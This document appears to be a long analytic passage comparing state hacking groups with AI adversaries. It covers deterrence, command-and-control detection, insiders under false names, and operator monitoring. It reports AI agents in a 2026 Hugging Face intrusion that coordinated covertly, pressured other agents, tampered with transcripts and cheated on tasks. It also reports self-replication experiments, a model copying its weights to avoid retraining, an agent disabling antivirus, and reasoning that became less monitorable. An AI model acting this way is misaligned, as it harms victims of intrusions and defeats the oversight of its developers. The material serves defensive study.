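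Observers disagreed about how much of the decline in Chinese economic cyber-espionage the agreement caused. In *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune, American security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise. But FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and The Diplomat concludes from FireEye's analysis that the agreement had only a small effect.

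The dates are also consistent with American pressure as a whole having had a larger effect. The 2014 indictment came before most of the decline, and SecurityWeek reports an even sharper drop in the lead-up to the Obama-Xi meeting, when the United States was threatening sanctions. However, China was also reforming its military and political system, and security companies were publicly exposing its hackers. FireEye lists all three developments without saying how much each contributed, and its counts can't separate their effects.

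Some of the hacking may also have moved or become harder to see. Gadgets 360's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016) quotes Kurt Baumgartner of Kaspersky, who saw a burst of new activity against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea from late 2015. One group, Mirage (also called APT15), had apparently stopped attacking the American energy sector and turned to Russian government and diplomatic targets. FireEye could count only the intrusions it observed, so its count would have fallen if groups became stealthier, even if they hacked just as much.

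The agreement was therefore probably one part of a longer campaign of pressure, and nobody can say how large a part. But if the Chinese government told its hackers to leave American companies alone, the order also protected companies that had never noticed an intrusion, which no network defence could have done. Defenders facing an AI with no sponsor would need some other way to stop intrusions they don't know about.

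### What an AI needs to keep going

An AI doesn't need wages or an office, but it always needs a computer to run on. AISI's *RepliBench*, which tests whether a model could copy itself and run independently, lists four requirements: the AI must obtain model weights, install them on new machines, find the money or computing power to run them, and keep its access without coming back under human control. To reach anything beyond those machines, it also needs credentials or some other way in.

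An AI running on its developer's machines already has its weights and computing power, but it depends on the company it is acting against. An AI running elsewhere no longer depends on the company, but it must meet all four requirements itself.

### On the developer's machines

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how completely an AI can depend on whatever keeps it running. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model pick out the eleven agents that did most to coordinate the attack. All eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, less than a day after the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. The agents that stopped together that night included members of two batches that had started at different times. The investigators suspect that an outside process stopped them, because they found no discussion among the agents of budgets that would all run out then.

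If the process was OpenAI's, it removed the attack's leaders about a week before anyone at the company connected its agents with the break-in. The agents had installed programs on other companies' machines, but the models directing those programs still ran at OpenAI. Stopping all of a human group's leaders at once would require a raid on their office, which a state sponsor would normally prevent.

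The agents that were still running depended on stolen access. When Hugging Face cut them off, it also asked Modal to shut them out of their base outside Hugging Face. One agent found that an access token (a kind of password for software) had expired, considered creating another and decided to wait. An agent that loses its credentials has to find new ones before its budget runs out or leave the job to a later agent, whereas a human group can come back with new ones months later.

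OpenAI told the investigators that it later deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and barred its researchers from using it. This stopped every instance at once and prevented new ones from starting. No government can do the same to a hacking group, because the group's members keep their skills even if the unit is disbanded.

AISI had the same advantage when agents took unsanctioned actions in its own July tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took nearly all of those actions. AISI reports that it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

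But that hour began only when somebody noticed, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took about two months to notice. A developer must also be willing to act, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff had advised against stopping a suspicious run. The more a company relies on its agents for ordinary work, the more it loses by switching them off on a suspicion. A strategic AI adversary would therefore have reason to make itself useful and keep any suspicion weak.

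METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed whether AI agents in these conditions could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR found agents noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an opponent's behaviour than at engineering work whose results are easy to check.

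The July attack fits both parts of this finding, since the agents organised themselves without permission but OpenAI traced the break-in to them soon after it began investigating. But METR's reassuring conclusion applies only to a company that is already looking for such behaviour, which OpenAI was not on 12 July. The conclusion also describes the models of early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

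### Running somewhere else

If an AI left its developer's machines, the developer could no longer switch it off, but the AI would have to rent, buy or steal computing power. Renting requires money and usually an account. In AISI's first round of tests, models were good at setting up rented machines and handling cryptocurrency, but every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use. AISI expected better image generation to improve that result substantially. Even an AI that passed such a check would still depend on paying for an account that the provider could close.

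The cost of hardware is a minor obstacle for a small model. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the price of renting a suitable processor at $1–2 an hour, which comes to roughly $700 to $1,500 for a month of continuous use. The most capable models may need far more hardware, possibly of a specialised kind.

Stolen machines cost the AI nothing, but their owners may notice a copy running on them. Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade list several signs, including unusual processor use, new programs serving a model and very large file transfers (the largest model they copied takes up about 119 gigabytes). These signs are routine at companies that work with AI, which own many of the machines powerful enough to run a large model. A copy would stand out most on an ordinary company's network, but the machines there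 probably couldn't run it.

Palisade tested whether models could break into a prepared machine and leave a working copy of a model there. Its figures exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Attacking model | Took full control of the machine | Left a working copy | Weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 runs | 2 of 36 (6%) | Another model's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) | Another model's |
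| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) | Another model's |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) | Its own |

The Claude models could already break in almost every time in 2025, so nearly all of their improvement came from getting the copy to work. OpenAI's models improved from no successes in 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 in 36 with GPT-5.4, excluding 46 further runs in which GPT-5.4 refused. Excluding refusals makes sense when judging a strategic adversary, because it would be unlikely to refuse to carry out its own plan.

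Claude and GPT copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights, which their developers keep on company servers. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether Claude or GPT could escape, but they suggest that a closed model could set up a different, openly available model to continue its work. Whether this would preserve the adversary depends on where its aim comes from. An aim that came from written instructions would survive the move, but one that came from a tendency in the original weights would be lost unless the new model shared it.

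Qwen's weights are public, so it faced no such obstacle. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with no human help after the first instruction. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues quote Mandiant's 2024 figure of 10 days for median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected.

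The researchers made this easy by using targets that each had one simple flaw, exposed their own login details and had a processor that could run the model. They also gave the agents the target's name. Outside the experiment, agents would have to find such machines themselves, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck. Real networks also often have monitoring and other protections that the targets lacked (Euronews, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate*, 2026). Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would have lasted.

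AISI's results cover more of the requirements but are older. Its Frontier AI Trends Report says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of its replication tests, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. If an AI had an independent 60 per cent chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4).

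Palisade's later results suggest that installation has become much less of an obstacle. Keeping access while people are trying to end it remains the least tested requirement, and it matters most to defenders. There is also little evidence that current models would try to leave. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

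### Can anyone deter an AI?

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening to punish it. Arrest takes away a person's freedom, sanctions restrict a person's or country's access to money, and retaliation harms a state's interests. These threats still apply when people use an AI as a tool, as the GTG-1002 operators did. A strategic AI adversary has no freedom or bank account for a court to take away, so the nearest equivalents are shutting it down and retraining it.

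Shutdown seems a weak threat to a single instance because its run will end soon anyway. During the July attack, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might help other agents. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiters" that looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One recruiter argued that its target could no longer get a passing score but could save hundreds of others.

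The agents did try to avoid some penalties. They warned newcomers not to look at the answers they had worked out, because they believed a scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen them. This suggests that a threat to an AI's aim may influence it more than a threat to one of its instances. A threat to shut down every copy might therefore have more effect, but nobody has tested this on an AI with a long-term aim of its own.

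Retraining directly threatens an AI's aim, but the available evidence suggests that retraining can backfire. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. The researchers built the situation to see how the model would react, so these rates don't predict how models behave in ordinary use. They show that an AI that expects retraining may try to escape it instead of behaving better.

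A threat also has to be conditional to deter. A hacker who stays within the law can expect to avoid prison, but developers retrain and retire models that have done nothing wrong. An AI that expects to be retrained or retired whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. To deter it, a developer would have to treat well-behaved models differently and convince the AI that it would keep doing so. The AI would also have to expect to be caught, as human hackers must for deterrence to work on them.

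Shutdown and retraining are more useful for preventing further harm than as deterrents. Prison stops a hacker from working even if the threat of it didn't deter him, and encrypting a model's weights stops the model regardless of its goals. Either measure works only if someone first notices the attack and identifies the model, and can reach every copy of it.

Governments can still deter the people an AI depends on. Fines or liability could give developers a reason to investigate early warnings, and computing providers a reason to check their customers. A state sponsor usually knows about the hacking and wants it to continue. A developer whose AI is working against it would normally want to stop the attack, so the pressure would mainly serve to make the developer look for signs of one. If the AI is already running on hijacked machines, the owners may not know they are supporting it, and threatening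 them will achieve little until somebody tells them.

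## Does command-and-control traffic still give the attacker away?

A hacking team in another country uses a command and control (C2) channel to direct the machines it has compromised. Defenders can look for that traffic even if they missed the break-in. An AI that makes its own decisions may need fewer orders from outside, or none.

### How defenders find a command channel

Companies usually block unsolicited connections from outside but let their own machines connect to websites and online services. Malware therefore tends to start the connection to a machine the attackers control. It collects any waiting command, runs it and sends back the output. If no command is waiting, it tries again later.

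Defenders look for four signs of this traffic:

- *Known bad addresses.* Investigators publish the internet addresses and domain names that attackers used in earlier intrusions, and defenders search their own records for them.
- *Odd destinations.* A payroll server that suddenly contacts a file-sharing site deserves a look, even if the site itself is harmless.
- *Unusual volumes.* A machine that normally sends out very little may be leaking data if it starts sending gigabytes. The Equifax attackers took data out in small portions, which makes this sign weaker.
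- *Regular contact.* A program that runs on a timer leaves much more even gaps between its connections than a person does.

If malware makes contact every 60 minutes on average and randomly varies each gap by up to 6 minutes either way, the gaps are spread evenly between 54 and 66 minutes. The standard deviation of an even spread is its width divided by √12, so here it is 12/√12, or about 3.5 minutes, which is about 6 per cent of the average gap.

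Suppose an employee visits a news site five times, with gaps of 5, 10, 15 and 210 minutes. The average gap is also 60 minutes, but the standard deviation is about 87 minutes, or roughly 144 per cent of the average. For visits at completely random times, the figure would be about 100 per cent. The malware is far more regular than either, even though its timing is deliberately varied.

Many legitimate programs also contact servers on a timer, for example to check for updates or new email. Regular contact is therefore most useful alongside another sign, such as a destination that no other machine in the company uses.

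### The Pyramid of Pain

Once defenders find a command channel they can block it, but some blocks cost the attacker much more than others. David Bianco (2013), in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain*, and the post before it, ranked indicators, the clues by which defenders detect an attacker, according to how hard they are to replace. He called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. From the bottom of the pyramid to the top, it runs:

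| Indicator that defenders block | What the attacker must do next |
|---|---|
| File hash (a code computed from a file's contents) | Change anything in the file, even a single bit |
| Internet address | Switch to another, often at no cost |
| Domain name | Register and host a new one, then wait up to a day or two for it to work everywhere |
| Distinctive traces on a network or machine | Work out what gave the tool away and reconfigure it |
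| Tool | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) | Learn new ways of working |

Bianco wrote the first post less than two weeks after Mandiant published its report on APT1. He complained that defenders were concentrating on the report's long list of domain names, which the group could replace fairly easily, and paying much less attention to an appendix describing how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method built on the same idea, that detection higher up the pyramid makes more work for the attacker.

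Most of these losses are human working time, so an AI could change them. In passages reposted by skybrian, Hugging Face writes that the agents that attacked it in July 2026 worked from temporary environments that each started from scratch. They rebuilt their tools, recovered their command channels and carried on each time. Losing a tool would probably delay such an attacker much less than a human team, which would make one of the most valuable levels of the pyramid less useful to defenders. A new domain name would still take just as long to spread across the internet, whether a human or an AI registered it.

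It is unclear how much defenders would hinder an AI attacker by blocking its methods. In Balassone and colleagues' experiment, one model used similar methods whichever hacking group it was imitating, so blocking those methods might hinder it a good deal. But the experiment didn't test how the model would respond if defenders blocked them one after another. It might switch to alternatives quickly, because its training covered many techniques.

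### Four arrangements

Whether a command channel exists at all depends on where the attacker's decisions are made.

| Arrangement | Traffic that remains | What the victim's network staff can see | Who else can see something |
|---|---|---|---|
| People direct malware | Commands going in, results coming out | Destinations, timing and volume | The owner of any server or service that relays the messages |
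| Malware queries a hosted model | Prompts and replies, and usually stolen data going elsewhere | Connections to an AI service, and the transfer of data | The model provider, which can read the prompts and replies |
| An agent attacks from outside and its model runs elsewhere | Commands and results at the victim's end, prompts and replies at the model's end | The commands and results only | The owner of the agent's base, and whoever runs the model |
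| An AI works inside the network it attacks | No outside commands needed, though data may still leave | Activity on internal machines, and any data leaving | The model provider, if the model runs outside the network |

"Can see" is an overstatement in some of these cases. Encryption often hides the content of a connection from the victim, leaving only its destination, timing and size visible. In the first arrangement, a service that relays messages may also be unable to read them.

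### Malware that uses an AI service

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that belongs to the first arrangement, although it might look like AI malware. Microsoft discovered it in July 2025 while investigating an intrusion that had already lasted several months. The attackers used OpenAI's Assistants service, which lets developers build custom AI agents, to relay messages. They left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the malware collected and ran them, then posted encrypted results to the same account.

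A joint review by Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the attackers' account had never used an AI model. The attackers gained a destination for their traffic that many companies trust, so a list of known bad addresses would have been little help. OpenAI could see the account's activity but not the contents of the encrypted messages. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled the account and the access key that the malware was using.

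LAMEHUG is an example of the second arrangement. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the Russian group APT28 used it against Ukraine in June 2025. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. LAMEHUG posed as an image generator while sending prompts to a Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face. The model returned Windows commands for collecting information about the computer and copying the user's documents into one folder. The malware ran these commands without checking them.

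Because a language model generated LAMEHUG's commands, the attackers didn't have to write them into the malware or send them during the intrusion. But LAMEHUG still sent the stolen files to a server that the attackers controlled, so a defender could detect the malware by that connection. The prompts were also revealing because they contained requests for commands to copy office documents from a user's folders, but only the company serving the model could read them in transit. APT28 probably used stolen access tokens, which would have made the requests appear to come from other customers.

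PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in the same month, was still experimental and couldn't yet compromise a network. One version was designed to prompt Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. Each rewrite would change the file's hash, but hashes are at the bottom of Bianco's pyramid because human attackers can change them with almost no effort.

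The rewriting would also create new evidence. Defenders can look for regular contact such as an hourly request to Gemini. The instructions required every new version to keep the same access key, so disabling that key would cut off all the copies from the model. Google says it disabled the assets connected with PROMPTFLUX.

QUIETVAULT, another program in Google's report, stole developers' credentials in real operations. It also searched the infected machine for other secrets, using AI tools the victim had already installed. The tools' traffic would probably have looked normal, because the owner used them for legitimate work. QUIETVAULT then uploaded what it found to a public GitHub page, which left a separate trace.

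Network staff can at least check which programs contact AI services. Microsoft published a search that counts each program's connections to OpenAI and the number of machines and days involved. A connection from an accounting program that had never used AI before would deserve investigation. LAMEHUG would have been harder to pick out this way, because it was disguised as an image generator, which has an obvious reason to contact an AI company. Elastic recommends using its similar rule to learn what normal use looks like, not as an alarm by itself. That seems sensible, because staff at a company that uses AI widely would soon ignore such an alarm.

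Much of the AI use in hacking produces no traffic on the victim's network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers increasingly used AI to speed up reconnaissance, deceptive messages and malware development. A team can do this work on its own computers before it contacts the victim. The victim then sees only the finished email or program, and the command channel is unchanged.

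### The command channel in the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 used the third arrangement. The models ran at OpenAI, and the agents worked through the application they had taken over at Modal. Hugging Face calls this application the "control, staging, and egress base" for the whole campaign, meaning the agents issued commands, prepared files and sent traffic from there.

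According to Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier quotes, the base had no direct network connection to the company's internal machines. The agents left messages in places both sides could reach. Malicious datasets carried their code onto Hugging Face's servers. The agents sent the results back through the company's public interface and through datasets they controlled, then read them from the base at Modal. Elastic adds that the agents also used public sites for sharing text and capturing web requests.

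*Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, a post by outside researchers on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the programs the agents installed checked for new commands about every 7 seconds. It looked for them in a dataset belonging to an official Hugging Face account. The researchers believe the agents had altered this dataset with a stolen staff credential.

This channel would have passed two of the four usual checks. It connected to Hugging Face's own website, which could not appear on a list of known bad addresses or look like an odd destination. The contacts were extremely regular and came up to about 500 times an hour, compared with once an hour in the earlier example. But a server that processes datasets probably fetches files from that website all day, so even this pattern may not have stood out.

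Unlike most victims, Hugging Face owned both the infected servers and the website where the messages were waiting, so it could examine records from both ends. Microsoft, by contrast, had to involve OpenAI to learn what the account behind SesameOp had been doing.

When one channel was blocked, the agents continued the attack through another. Hugging Face calls this "self-migrating" command and control. Elastic points out that this method seldom leaves defenders a malicious domain name that stays useful. It recommends looking for a program that contacts a destination for the first time, or that encodes data just before sending it. These signs stay useful when the address changes, although legitimate software sometimes produces them too.

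The agents were not especially careful. They put "c2" in the names of many of their command scripts, and the program that checked for commands every 7 seconds received them unencrypted, so anyone who found the file could have read them. The outside researchers could study some of the agents' malicious code because a public collection of statistics about Hugging Face had automatically saved it. Other scripts improved during the attack, and the later ones encrypted their results. The researchers suggest that the agents may have believed they were in a hacking exercise, and leave open whether an AI with other motives would be stealthier.

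The base at Modal was the best source of evidence. While working to end the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from there. It reconstructed the attack by matching these logs with its own records and using AI models to decode most of the hidden messages. Without the logs, the company might have reconstructed part of the attack from its own records, but it would have had much less to match them against.

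Investigators of human teams have also long benefited from access to the machines that attackers work through. Mandiant, for example, used it to trace most of APT1's logins to Shanghai. The logs from Modal showed what the agents had done, but Hugging Face still couldn't tell which model was behind them, because that information was at OpenAI.

### Does AI remove the evidence or move it?

Even if it needs no human orders, an AI that attacks from outside still has to get its commands into the network and its results out, as the Hugging Face agents did thousands of times. That creates traffic defenders could detect. Outside intruders can disguise some of their commands, as Balassone and colleagues' agents did when they took over the defenders' own management tool. Only the fourth arrangement comes close to eliminating command traffic. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company's internal software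 store, they could coordinate through the store itself and needed no outside server.

If the attacker uses a hosted AI model, the provider can also look for evidence in the prompts and replies, which can reveal much more than network traffic. For example, the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the domain name of its command server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this helped it disrupt the group's campaign. A victim could have found the domain name in its own network records, but an encryption key doesn't normally appear there.

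The provider still has to recognise that a prompt comes from an attacker. TEMP.Zagros posed as a student with a university project, and a group with links to China claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. Google acknowledges that the competition prompts would have been harmless from a real participant. A later Google report describes the group UNC2814 telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. Network defenders face similar uncertainty when they judge traffic, but they at least know what their own machines are supposed to be doing.

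Providers also block defenders by mistake. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack using commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so a provider that watched more strictly for attackers might also obstruct more defenders.

A company can have all the evidence of an attack and still not read it in time. OpenAI had its agents' prompts, replies and reasoning throughout the July attack, but Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first.

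An attacker can avoid the provider by running a model on its own machines. After the commercial services refused to help with its investigation, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own infrastructure, and none of the attack data left its systems. An attacker could keep its prompts private in the same way.

But doing so would make some attackers' traffic easier to spot. Qwen's weights are public, so APT28 could have run the model behind LAMEHUG on its own server. Hugging Face would then have seen nothing, but the malware on Ukrainian computers would have had to get its commands from APT28's server instead of from a well-known AI company. That would be an ordinary command channel to an unfamiliar server, which network staff could notice and block.

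The attacker could escape both kinds of monitoring by running the model on the victim's machines, but on an ordinary office network the model itself would probably stand out. An AI that already works inside the network avoids this problem, because the network's owner has installed the model or approved the connection to it.

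## Is an adversary that starts inside the network harder to catch?

An AI agent a company has installed already has an account, a connection and permission to work. An outside team has to obtain all of these, and defenders get many of their chances to notice an intrusion while the team is trying to obtain them.

| Step in an outside intrusion | What defenders might notice | With valid access from the start |
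|---|---|---|
| Scanning for a weakness | Odd requests in web traffic records | Unnecessary for systems the actor already uses |
| Breaking in | An alert on the attacked server | Unnecessary |
| Installing a backdoor | A new hidden program | Unnecessary while the access lasts |
| Setting up command and control (C2) | Contact with an unfamiliar address | Unnecessary if the actor makes its own decisions |
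| Collecting credentials and spreading | An account on systems it has never used | Needed only to go beyond the access it has |
| Gathering data | Far more queries than usual | Still needed, but may look like assigned work |
| Taking data out or doing damage | Outgoing traffic, altered or missing files | Still needed |

If each of these seven steps gave defenders an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing, they would notice 79 per cent of outside intrusions (1 − 0.8^7). An adversary that starts inside has only the last three steps left, so they would notice it 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^3). Real steps are neither independent nor equally visible, but skipping the first four still lowers the chance of detection.

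Events on OpenAI's network in 2026 are consistent with this. The company had given its agents a shared password for Artifactory, its internal software store, to install programs. In May they used that password to build their first message board, which OpenAI notes didn't require exploiting a vulnerability. An internal team saw some of this activity, but OpenAI describes no security alert until agents did something more conspicuous, starting with the network scan in June. After the alert on 19 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

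Inside access can also make a backdoor unnecessary. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. OpenAI points out that they therefore did not need to keep a hidden program on the system, so defenders searching for one would have found nothing.

### Employees under false names

Human adversaries can start inside the network too. North Korea has deployed thousands of skilled IT workers around the world to take remote jobs under false, stolen or borrowed American identities, according to court documents summarised in the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. The Arizona scheme alone used 68 stolen identities and defrauded 309 American businesses.

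The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, published in April 2026, describes another such scheme. From about 2021 to October 2024, its organisers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The companies sent laptops to US addresses, where paid helpers hosted hundreds of them and attached devices that let the workers control them from abroad. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million.

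Other cases follow the same pattern. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes a man who sold stolen identities to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. When two more laptop hosts received 18 months in prison each, the Justice Department counted their sentences as the seventh and eighth of this kind in five months.

These workers didn't have to break in. An employer's network staff would probably have seen the correct laptop log in from an American home with the correct password. Someone working from abroad under this arrangement had access to export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor for about ten weeks in early 2024. Much of the evidence investigators seized was outside the employers' networks, including 29 financial accounts and more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices.

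The court cases can't show how many such workers remain undiscovered. The Justice Department's figure for the whole programme, hundreds of millions of dollars a year, comes from a May 2022 advisory.

An installed AI agent has no stolen identity, bank account or person hosting its laptop that could lead investigators to it. But the company knows which model it installed and who supplied it, whereas these employers didn't know who they had hired. An AI that starts inside is therefore harder to notice than an outside team, but usually much easier to identify once someone notices it.

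### What is normal for an AI agent?

Defenders often use anomaly detection to find dishonest insiders. It compares an account's behaviour with a baseline of what is normal for that account, and it works best when normal behaviour varies little.

Suppose an accountant opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. If somebody uses the accountant's login to copy 500 extra files, that day's total of 540 is 50 standard deviations above the average. An AI research agent might open 2,000 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1,500 because its tasks vary so much. The same theft would bring its total to 2,500, which is only a third of a standard deviation above the average. An alarm sensitive enough to catch this would go off on many ordinary days.

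Detection is also harder because real attacks are rare. A company might run 10,000 agent episodes a day, only one of them hostile. If its detector flagged 99 per cent of hostile episodes and 1 per cent of harmless ones, staff would have to check about 100 false alarms for every real attack it caught.

Irregular's simulated company shows how ordinary an agent's attack can look. The agent that broke into the document system had an account there, internet access and the ability to run any code, because its research work required them. During the break-in it read web pages, looked up public source code, ran a short program and requested a document, all of which were normal kinds of action for it. The clearest sign of the attack was that it requested the document as an administrator, although its own account had only ordinary rights.

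In another of Irregular's scenarios, an agent managed a backup server, and antivirus software blocked a file that a user had asked the agent to download. Irregular says the agent would most likely give up, but in some runs it tried to disable the antivirus software, and in one it stored the malware. Backing up files doesn't require disabling antivirus software, so a fixed rule against it would catch the attempt without any baseline. Such rules still work on AI agents, but they cover only actions that someone has thought to forbid.

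A baseline can also be wrong from the start if the agents are already misbehaving when defenders record it. The part of Artifactory that held the main July message board also contained about 18.8 million entries that were not messages. From a sample, Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of these came from agents cheating on cyber tasks. They thought fewer than 5 per cent looked like legitimate use. Software trained on this activity would have treated cheating as normal.

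People can make a similar mistake. OpenAI's responders might have been more alarmed by the June scan if the agent running it had been assigned to fill in a spreadsheet rather than take a hacking test.

An operator can improve on a general baseline by considering each agent's task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark behind the July attack. Those 198 made up only 22 per cent of the benchmark, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The company could therefore have focused its monitoring on long runs of unsolved tasks, even when the agents' traffic looked normal. It found this pattern only after the attack, although ExploitGym's creators had already warned that many tasks were impossible.

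### What an operator can do that an employer can't

When an employer suspects someone, it can read their work email and suspend their account. The operator of an AI model can do much more.

A company running an AI agent can record every command the agent issues, every result that comes back and, with many models, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. After the July attack, OpenAI used such records to review millions of runs, including runs from the models' training. It traced the message boards back to 12 May, when an agent that couldn't reach a protein database left a note asking others to upload it.

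The records also showed how some of the agents' habits developed. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often over the course of one training run. An employer has no comparable record of how an employee learned to cheat. But OpenAI already had much of this evidence while the habits were forming, and its training kept rewarding them.

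The operator can also halt a model everywhere at once, provided it finds every copy. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they shut down another little-used version they had since identified.

An operator that has saved the model, its context and the state of its machine can also rerun an episode from the same point, perhaps changing only the instructions to see whether the agent still attacks. This is harder when many agents interact, because a faithful rerun of one July agent would need the message board exactly as it stood at that moment. Containing the model can also hinder an investigation. OpenAI had locked the research model away by the time Wijk and colleagues arrived, so they couldn't question or test it.

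Finally, the operator can test copies of a model before relying on it. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model in ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's programming product could reduce this rate to less than 1 per cent of the rate under its plainer research set-up. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), new models like GPT-6 Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally. These tests are good at finding agents that misbehave openly, as the July agents did, but a strategic AI adversary might recognise that it is being tested.

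### How good were the records of the July attack?

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is a demanding test of the operator's advantage, because OpenAI had recorded far more about its agents than a company normally knows about its staff. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries.

At first the investigators had only a fraction of this. On their first visit to OpenAI they worked with about 80 transcripts, and later about 285. To check whether these were enough, they took a random sample of 100 messages, picked out the 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and could trace about a quarter. So the investigators had been studying the attack without seeing most of the agents' activity.

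On the third visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts from nearly every agent that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more only to an agent. They estimate that the final collection covers a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts still didn't give the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to check the time.

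Reading the records was also expensive. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of it was spent on the message board and on repeated searches. A live monitor that read each transcript once would cost less per transcript, but it would have to cover the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

The AI analysts that did most of the reading were often unreliable. In one case, an attacking agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the point of view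 of the agent they were reading about.

The analysts also ran on one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they don't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm this.

The attacking agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests. The investigators can't rule out much larger alterations, but they think these are unlikely because they would then have expected to find some of intermediate size too.

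The investigators were slow to notice even these tests. An early search for deception missed that agents had succeeded in altering transcripts, and the investigators learned of it only on their third visit. The search that eventually found these cases missed others, including one by the agent that had started the main board.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, in which none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be correct if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the same cases. Only the first explanation would mean that the monitors had an accurate record.

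The written reasoning seems to have survived better than the record of actions. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. The July agents also wrote openly about their plans, but future investigators may not be able to rely on agents doing so.

### Less revealing reasoning

Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect its misbehaviour. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

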